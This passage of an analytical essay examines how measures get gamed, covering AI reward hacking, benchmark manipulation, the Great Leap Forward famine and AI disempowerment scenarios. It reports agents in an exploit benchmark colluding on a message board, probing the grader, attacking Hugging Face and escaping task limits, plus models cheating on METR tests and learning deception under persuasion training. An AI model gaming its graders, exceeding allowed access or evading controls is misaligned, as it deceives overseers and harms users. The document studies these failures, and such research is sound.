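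OpenAI and METR give different accounts of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood, concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked.

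The sequence of events favours METR's account. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check whether they had used the intended flaw. For many of the agents, the intended flaw could not lead to the flag. The agents hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how the grader decided.

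OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days trying to satisfy the check they wrongly expected. This looks more like reward-seeking than a habit of reusing hacks that had worked before. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as acting on what the system believes the grader rewards.

OpenAI also found evidence that training had encouraged such behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high score, which reinforced the method. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that such cheating had increased during the training runs that led to the research model. Attempts to use parts of the computer system not meant for the task had also increased, especially when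 the proper tools were missing or broken.

ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. Both findings fit the training example, in which a system gains most from hacking when honest work earns no reward.

Reward hacking explains less well why agents helped one another. METR found that some agents ran risky experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the others information. Some reasoned that they had already spoiled their own chances, but a system pursuing only its own score would still have gained nothing by helping. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it found that some had learned during training to improvise other channels, which the rewards then reinforced.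 Training in cooperation is therefore a likely second cause. Human decisions also contributed. In late June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and advised that it didn't need to be stopped.

Both reports have weaknesses. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's review of its own records. METR had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. Anthropic investigated security incidents involving its own models and could not identify a single root cause. Reward hacking probably explains what OpenAI's agents were trying to achieve, but the scale of the incident also depended on impossible tasks, large budgets, cooperation and weak security.

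### Remedies and their measured effects

The most direct remedy is to fix the task so that the hack no longer scores well, and this works best before training begins. In the training example, suppose the developer notices the problem when hacking has reached 92% and fixes the tests so that the hack scores zero. Honest work still scores only 0.3, so its advantage over the hack is smaller than the hack's advantage used to be. The system still hacks in 36% of its attempts after ten more updates, and in 3% after about twenty.

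Fixes are also never complete. OpenAI writes that it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but that some slip through as tasks grow more complex. Rogero reports that when the Chinese developer Qwen blocked certain ways of looking up answers, its agents tried to reach them with other commands. Measured benefits are harder to find than failures. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, and hypothesises, with some supporting evidence, that better training environments are the reason.

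Another option is to tell the system not to cheat. METR tried several instructions on a task that o3 hacked in 80% of runs.

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

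None of these sentences helped much. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project, found a wording that worked better. In that set-up, o3 hacked in all ten runs. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction with more detail about the situation cut the number to three in ten. The samples are small, although chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. A model judged which runs were hacks. There were also signs that o3 recognised it was in a test, so its response to the new wording may not carry over to ordinary work.

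The instructions for ExploitGym stated that only the intended flaw counted, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for a way around it. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This is by far the largest of the three effects, but it covers only break-ins, while the other two experiments counted any kind of hack. OpenAI also changed the software, so the result does not show what the instructions would achieve alone.

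With *inoculation prompting*, the developer takes the opposite approach and tells the system during training that hacking is acceptable. The system still learns to hack, but because it is following instructions, it has less reason to learn to disobey or deceive people in general. MacDiarmid and co-authors reported that this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, even though the model hacked in more than 99% of its attempts. Hacking then resembles pursuing points in one of Nguyen's games more than acting on a value the system has adopted.

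Inoculation does not help a user who wants working code, because the system still hacks its tests. Rogero notes that researchers have a limited understanding of why it works and that others have found gaps in its protection. MacDiarmid and co-authors recommend it as one layer of defence among several. If it holds up, its main use will be against hacks that the developer has not found and so cannot fix.

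OpenAI also plans to use additional scoring models in training to check for unsafe or dishonest behaviour. Organisers usually respond this way, by adding another measure. Whether it helps will depend on how hard the new scorers are to game. Højmark and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a model that behaves honestly because it expects a grader to reward honesty may stop when that expectation changes.

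### Where the comparison with organisations fails

Surrogation has no close counterpart in these experiments, because a reward-seeking model can represent the measure and the purpose separately and follow the grader when the two conflict. The model is more like a Wells Fargo banker who knew that an account was worthless and opened it anyway. But the banker feared for her job and had values that didn't come from the bank. The reward in training is only a number that the developer's software uses to adjust the model, and any motive that might restrain hacking also has to come from training.

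Behaviour also spreads differently in AI systems than in organisations. The same network produces all of an AI system's behaviours, so rewarding one can change others that the grader never saw, whereas a school that copies another school's drill does not start to falsify its accounts as a result. Experiments on generalisation therefore matter, and the literature on organisations offers little basis for predicting their results.

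Copies of a system also share their habits. In the tipping model, gaming stays rare if enough honest colleagues can notice it. Thousands of agents running the same AI model do not provide that check. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, and over 90% quickly joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

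In other ways, AI developers are better placed than the head of a bank or a ministry. They can train two copies of a system that differ in a single belief, which nobody could do with two groups of bankers. They can also return to a version saved before the hacking began, repair the tasks and repeat the training, so a bad year need not leave the lasting distrust that Tirole describes. They lose this second advantage if they have already used the faulty system's answers to train its successor, as happened with the goblins.

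## How competition between AI developers distorts its own measures

AI developers compete for customers, investors and staff, and a high place in a public ranking helps attract all three. Independent groups run many rankings, but they need the developers' cooperation to test new systems. Developers also choose which models to enter, and their training data may already contain the test questions.

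### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents.

Some developers tested several versions of a model in private and published the score of only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten. They found none from academic laboratories. Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result through luck, as when a borrower publishes only the best of several credit ratings. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a margin of error of 20 points, the best score would be about 20 points too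 high on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this with models from Cohere, where many of them work. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the scores do not prove that one version was better. But a developer that published only the higher score would have gained several places.

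Arena's operators disputed much of this. They replied that any developer may test several versions, and that they had published their policy in March 2024. They put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. They also objected that the larger estimates came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores. The paper is inconsistent about that simulation, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

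Fresh votes remove luck, as Arena says, but not the advantage of a version that happens to suit Arena's voters, and a developer with 27 versions has more chances to find one. Arena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers identify their best model. It is a benefit only if the answers voters prefer at a glance also serve users best.

Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one the public could download. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version. In a later post, Willison complained that Arena's reply to the researchers did not address what he saw as their most interesting point, that developers who can hide their lower scores have a reason to game the ranking.

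Private tests also give developers more of the visitors' requests to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In one experiment, they replaced 70% of a model's training examples with Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena points out that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the result may not hold for human voters. Still, this uneven improvement is what one would expect from teaching to the test.

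Singh and colleagues have a stake in this, because Cohere competes on Arena. They recommend that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. By September 2025, Arena's operators, who then called the site LMArena, had a policy of marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived (LMArena, 2025). They still let developers test several versions without disclosing all the results.

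### Faults in two coding benchmarks

Developers also advertise their scores on fixed sets of problems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 faults from public software projects, which a model has to repair without seeing the tests that check its repairs. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 often failed. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that the problem description didn't include, and others checked for features it didn't specify.

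These 82 or so problems make up about 16% of the set, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, so better programming could add little, though having seen the answers could still raise it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, occasionally word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it recalled a parameter that only the hidden tests required and that appeared in the software's release notes. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the solutions are on public websites that many developers use for training.

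OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken. Most of the flaws cause correct solutions to fail, so a score of 80% when about 30% of the tasks are broken suggests that models pass some tasks for the wrong reasons, although they may also guess some unstated requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

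OpenAI competes on these tests, so it is not a neutral auditor. But it also uses such scores when deciding whether a model is safe to release. This gives it a reason to want accurate ones, since a flawed benchmark can mislead the developer as well as its customers.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The aim was to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes people when the model can complete it half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Figures reported by R&D World show that the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

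| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting a hack as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success treats gaming the test as skill. Discarding the hacks removed the data for several of the longest tasks, so the middle estimate has an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule. A customer comparing the two models could not tell whether Sol was hardly better or more than 20 times as capable.

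METR also depended on OpenAI for access to the model and its private reasoning. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. The post was unflattering to OpenAI, so there is no sign that the approval requirement softened the main finding, but a less confident evaluator might have been more cautious.

### Why larger prizes can reduce gaming

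These cases suggest that developers would game their measures less if they competed less. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, present a model in which the opposite can happen. Each contestant divides his effort between creative work *a*, such as devising a method that suits the problem, and mechanical work *b*, such as trying thousands of standard settings. His average score is

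score = ν(*a*, θ) + ξ(*b*, γ)

Here θ is his ability, which makes creative work more productive, and γ is the capability of the available AI tools, which makes mechanical work more productive. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns. The organiser wants creative work but sees only the score. Qiu and colleagues say a contestant manipulates his performance if he does more mechanical work, but no more creative work, than he would without the prizes.

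Suppose a weak contestant's first hour of mechanical work adds 10 points, his second 8, his third 6 and his fourth 4, while his first hour of creative work adds 5. Without a prize, he works for two hours, both mechanical. A small prize makes a third hour worthwhile, and he manipulates by spending it on mechanical work too. A larger prize makes a fourth hour worthwhile, and he spends it on creative work, which now adds more points. The larger prize makes him more useful, though he does as much mechanical work as he did for the small one.

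The model's general result is that more unequal prizes reduce the share of contestants who manipulate. Prizes count as more unequal only if every step up the ranking is worth at least as much as before and some steps are worth more. Replacing graded prizes with a single prize for the winner does not qualify, because second place would then be worth no more than last. The model also breaks down if AI tools become good enough. Everyone then relies on mechanical work alone, and the scores can no longer be used to tell who has ability.

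Qiu and colleagues tested parts of the model on 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the most accurate predictions. They used a language model to count creative and mechanical techniques in the code that contestants shared. Non-experts averaged about 0.9 creative techniques, and experts in the same contest used about 0.4 more. Both groups used roughly the same number of mechanical techniques. The experts' scores were about 3.6 percentage points higher.

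This supports the model's account of who does creative work, but it doesn't test the claim about prizes, since the researchers did not compare contests with more and less unequal prizes. The measurements are also rough. Only about 3% of entries came with public code, and a stronger language model gave the same label to just 63% of the techniques first labelled creative.

In Braganza's simulations, fiercer competition meant that more people lost, and the losers became discouraged or left. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, fiercer competition means that each place is worth more, and nobody leaves. Competition therefore does not always corrupt the measure. Higher stakes can help if contestants have exhausted the easy ways to raise their scores and must do real work to gain more. They are unlikely to help if a single hack gives full marks, because the hack has no diminishing returns and a bigger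 prize makes it more tempting.

### Models trained to win over an audience

A developer's customers may use AI to compete for buyers or votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each text had to stay true to a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article.

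The model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then learned from the version most of them preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for false or harmful content. The table shows the second method's results. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its original version exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

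| Task | Model | Gain in wins | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. One trained model invented a silicone casing for a product, and another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Campaign statements also used more populist language, and social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour more often. But Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

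Some of the changes are very small. For Llama's sales pitches, the rise is about three more misleading texts in 1,024, which is within the variation between repeated checks. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. It does the same with figures for votes and disinformation, which come from different models.

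The main limitation is that the audience was simulated. Real buyers can return a product that does not match its description, and real voters can read a correction. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the pitches were more persuasive, but does not show that the false claims were the reason. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, training still increased wins, populism and misleading sales claims. Election disinformation no longer rose on average, and harmful encouragement fell slightly.

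The experiment also did not vary the amount of competition. Both versions of each training text came from the same model, so a monopolist that trained its model to please customers might get the same result. The study is better evidence about the danger of optimising for approval than about rivalry. It does show that a developer can block such training. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job, though it had no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

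### Promises to pause

Competition may also change the rules that developers set for themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development and the world might be no safer.

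This can be read as drift, since Anthropic relaxed its own rule because the rule had become burdensome. But Anthropic may never have kept the original promise when it was really tested, in which case the new policy is more honest. On either reading, whether Anthropic stops now depends partly on how close its competitors are, as well as on how dangerous its model is.

The following summer, developers did pause some of their work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models after another agent got around its controls. Reuters, citing the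 *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks.

These decisions are evidence that companies can pause despite competition. But each company was responding to failures of its own systems, which could have harmed its customers and reputation, so caution was partly in its own interest. Both companies also released new flagship models in September. Anthropic's argument in February concerned the harder choice of letting rivals get ahead for the sake of everyone's safety. OpenAI's September pause, which had no fixed end, came closest to that.

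On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which a company can take without its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Later that month, six companies signed a legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Joint pacing would answer Anthropic's objection to stopping alone if each company could check whether the others had slowed down.

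### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily to influence who will write the law, using super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Their main dispute was whether Congress should replace the states' AI laws with a single national framework. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two largest super PAC networks.

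| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A network can improve its record by supporting candidates who would win anyway.

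Both networks concentrated on the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed Federal Election Commission filings. According to the summary of his results in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

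About $21.3 million of the primary money was spent for or against Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, while NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending on his behalf at $15 million. Bores lost even though his side spent more. He said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

The filings are an incomplete record of who paid. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. The largest named donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million. In September, Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million donation. Sledge also found that the network had passed more than $30 million through new companies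 in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's largest bet in the general election was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on her, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First could point to the House wins of Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the architects of two far-reaching state AI laws, but several Republicans it had supported lost.

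It is hard to say how much AI money or AI policy affected these results, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, so open support from the industry may have hurt some candidates. Money from rival AI companies supported opposite sides, and the side that wanted lighter rules lost most of its difficult races. This does not fit a simple version of Zingales's circle, in which profits buy political power and that power protects profits.

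However, election results cannot show whether the spending made politicians more cautious. A lawmaker who saw what Bores faced might decide not to propose an AI bill, and a newly elected member may remember who helped her in the primary. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and a smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, has promised to oppose candidates the industry supports.

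## Whether such drift could end in catastrophe

In most of the contests described so far, voters, courts or regulators could still step in. Some writers on AI argue that a similar drift across a whole economy could end with people losing control of their future or dying out. The closest human precedent is the famine in China from 1959 to 1961. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives estimates of the death toll from 16.5 to 45 million.

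### Harvest reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years and raise its harvests. The central government judged local officials by the harvests they reported, so the officials competed on figures they supplied themselves.

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes the race to report higher yields that followed. In July 1958 the highest reported rice yield was about 24 tonnes per hectare. Eight weeks later, officials in Guangdong claimed 450 tonnes, which no field can produce. All 22 provinces in the data overstated that year's harvest, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong). Leaders in Beijing knew that the reports were inflated but not by how much. Even after allowing for exaggeration, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture expected 425 million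 tonnes of grain, or 375 million at worst, but the actual harvest was about 200 million.

The false reports did so much harm because the state used them to decide how much grain to take. According to He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, local officials had to procure 80 to 90% of any surplus. Suppose a county harvests 100 units of grain and needs 70 for food and seed. If officials report the harvest accurately, the surplus is 30, and at a rate of 85% the state takes about 26 and leaves 74. If they report 150, the surplus appears to be 80, so the state takes 68 and leaves 32, less than half of what the county needs. Officials who had exaggerated could either admit it or seize the farmers' food. Many accused farmers of hiding grain and searched their homes.

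Between 1957 and 1959, the Chinese state took 40% more grain while output fell by 13%. It exported a record 4.16 million tonnes in 1959. It also cut the area sown with grain by about 10%, because its leaders were worried about having too much.

Nobody outside the chain of reports could easily correct them. The state had closed the private grain markets, so prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers celebrated the record yields, local governments controlled the statistical offices, and officials staged the leaders' inspection tours of the countryside. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false reports in 1959, Mao purged him.

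Provincial officials do not seem to have believed their own figures. Fan and colleagues find that by 1959 these officials were returning more grain to peasants in the provinces where the famine was worst, while Beijing gave those provinces no systematic help until 1961. Their misreporting therefore looks like a result of fear rather than surrogation. The evidence that Beijing did not know about the famine is less conclusive, because a few reports of shortages reached it in 1959 and it told local officials to find solutions themselves.

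Late in 1960, Mao heard of mass deaths in the prefecture of Xinyang and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province early the next year. The government then reversed most of its policies, and grain imports rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961. The leaders got accurate information by bypassing the officials who reported to them, but by then millions of people had died.

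### How much the contest for promotion explains

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of career incentives is *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011), which compared provinces led by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked just below. The next rank above full member was the Politburo, which had only about 20 members, most of them veterans of the revolution (Farley, 2011, *Displays of Loyalty*). Full members therefore had little hope of promotion, while alternates could still hope to become full members.

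Provinces led by alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher, which Kung and Chen associated with roughly 1.1 additional deaths per 1,000 people. They calculated that rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate.

These figures are no longer reliable. Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao challenged the study in 2014. In a notice on the original article, the editors of the American Political Science Review (2023) referred readers to this critique and warned that misreported models and wrongly compiled indicators may "make the core findings unreliable". The original data are unavailable, so nobody can simply repeat the calculation.

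Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should otherwise be similar. The difference in procurement between these two groups was three times the average difference between full and alternate members. This supports the original idea, but with so few provinces there can't have been many leaders close to the line.

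He and Wu's data on about 1,400 counties suggest that officials acted out of fear as well as ambition. In 1957 and 1958 the party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists" and punished them, often for criticisms that Mao had invited. In counties with more victims, officials later exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people starved. He and Wu find no increase in the turnover of county party secretaries, so replacing cautious officials with zealots probably explains little of this. The officials who kept their posts apparently changed their behaviour.

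Many people might have died even if the reports had been honest. Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent high mortality. Surprisingly, the deaths were concentrated in the more productive regions. Their explanation is that the state set quotas in advance from past harvests and took a larger share from productive regions. When harvests fell, these regions had the largest shortfall and still had to deliver their quotas. Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43% of the deaths to this inflexible system.

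Fan and colleagues object that the system had been flexible enough to reduce quotas after the floods of 1954 and 1956. They think it failed in 1959 and 1960 because Beijing did not know how far output had fallen. The two explanations overlap, so the percentages that different studies assign to different causes should not be added together. Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, blame a broader failure of central planning, in which the government expected collective farms to be much more productive and sped up industrialisation on that assumption. Millions of workers left the fields, and those who remained had less reason to work hard on communal farms. The government itself blamed bad weather.

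The competition to report high yields was therefore one cause among several, and its share of the deaths is unknown. But it shows that when one authority controls the food supply and relies on the contestants for information, their contest can contribute to a catastrophe none of them wanted. The episode also shows that even a very repressive government could change course after it learned the truth. Anyone who argues that AI could cause a permanent catastrophe has to explain why such a recovery would fail.

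### Christiano's two stories

In the first of two stories in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a society that gets more and more of what it can measure and less of what it wants.

The argument's first premise is that trial and error can improve only what somebody can score. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from coming forward, and nobody can tell which from the number alone. AI makes trial and error much more powerful because it can search through far more strategies than people can. It therefore helps more with goals that are easy to score than with goals that are not.

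People notice the problem and repair the measures, which works for a time. But as companies and governments become more complex, people can no longer find the faults without AI, and they have to judge the AI's repairs by another measure. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is going, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

There is good evidence for the first steps of this story. Reward hacking is a small-scale example, and organisations have pursued crude measures for as long as anyone has studied them. There is much less evidence for the step in which repair fails. OpenAI's plan to use more scoring models to catch bad behaviour resembles the beginning of that step, but people at OpenAI can still inspect the results.

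Christiano's second story is about AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep and deploy the systems that score well, so a system that wanted influence would have a reason to score well too, and good scores cannot rule out that motive. In the story, many such systems come to run factories, weapons and power grids. They behave well while people can still replace them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster weakens human control, and many of them stop cooperating at about the same time.

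The influence-seeking story requires a motive that extends beyond a single task, and Anthropic did not find one in the model it trained on hackable tasks. If a system pursues only its present score, whoever controls the grader can steer it, at least until the system gains control of the grader. An influence-seeking system would be harder to steer because it would be using the score as a means to something else. The first story does not require such a motive, so evidence against influence-seeking does not weaken it.

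### Companies and states that no longer need people

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a catastrophe that nobody intends in his 2021 essay "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like". In his main example, companies adopt AI managers because they decide faster and earn more. Companies that insist on human approval fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and their owners become rich while understanding less and less of what the companies do. Regulators can't keep up either. Eventually this "production web" uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. By then people depend on it too heavily to shut it down.

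Critch mainly argues that replacing any one participant would not stop the process. If one company appointed cautious managers, its competitors would take over its business, much as careless laboratories outgrow careful ones in the simulation by Smaldino and McElreath. The argument therefore holds only if competition is strong enough to remove every company that slows down, and laws are too weak or too late to slow them all down together. Automated companies must also be able to prosper mainly by selling to one another, since people who have lost their income buy little.

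Jan Kulveit and five co-authors extended the argument beyond companies in their 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment". They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials to carry out orders, all of whom can refuse. Cultures depend on people choosing to pass on stories and ideas. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and produce the stories, these institutions can neglect people with less harm to themselves.

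The paper adds that if people lost influence in one area, their position in the others would weaken. An AI company with large profits can lobby for favourable laws, and a government that depends on the company's taxes has a reason to pass them. AI-written media may then persuade voters that the new arrangement is normal. People could lose their influence permanently without any AI system trying to seize power.

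Oil states partly test the claim about governments, because they need less tax from their citizens. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, perhaps because it already had strong institutions. The rulers of oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so this evidence cannot show what would happen if rulers did not need them.

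### Pressure and correction

All these arguments assume that AI increases the pressure on measures faster than it improves measurement. They also assume that outside checks weaken as the drift proceeds, although the checks might respond to it instead. The second assumption matters more, as a small model with invented numbers illustrates.

Let *G* be the gap between what a society's contests reward and what people want from them, on a scale from 0 to 100. Pressure on the measures adds *p* points a year, and outside checks remove a fraction *c* of the gap:

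yearly change in *G* = *p* − *cG*

If the pressure *p* is 4 and *c* is 0.2, the gap settles at 20. If AI raises *p* to 6, the gap settles at 30, which is worse but stable.

Suppose the checks weaken as the gap grows, because the people who run them lose influence or rely on misleading information. The simplest version replaces *c* with 0.2 · (1 − *G*/100). With a pressure of 4, the gap still settles, at about 28. But the checks can remove at most 5 points a year, when the gap is 50, so if the pressure rises to 6, the gap never settles. It grows by only one or two points a year for a long time and takes roughly four decades to reach 100.

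If AI also doubles the strength of the checks while raising the pressure from 4 to 6, the gap falls to about 18. So someone can accept that AI will put more pressure on measures and still expect things to improve. Nobody has estimated these quantities for a real society, and a single number for the gap hides large differences between, say, hospitals and elections.

### Objections and replies

History gives some reason to expect correction. China's leaders eventually learned of the famine, Hungarian voters removed a government that had rewritten the electoral rules, and Indian researchers got more honest pollution reports within two years. Kulveit and co-authors can reply that each correction depended on people whom the system could not ignore. Liu Shaoqi could visit a village and understand what he saw, and Hungary's government still needed votes. An automated economy might be too complex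 for a visitor to understand, and a government with automated police might have less to fear from voters.

This reply is strongest for a distant future in which AI has replaced nearly everyone, and weaker for the years before that, when people could still prevent it. In the 2026 American elections, for example, the AI industry's candidates lost most of their difficult races. Democracies also look after many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners. But pensioners can vote, and most workers expect to become one, so pensioners have more support than people would if AI had made everyone's work unnecessary.

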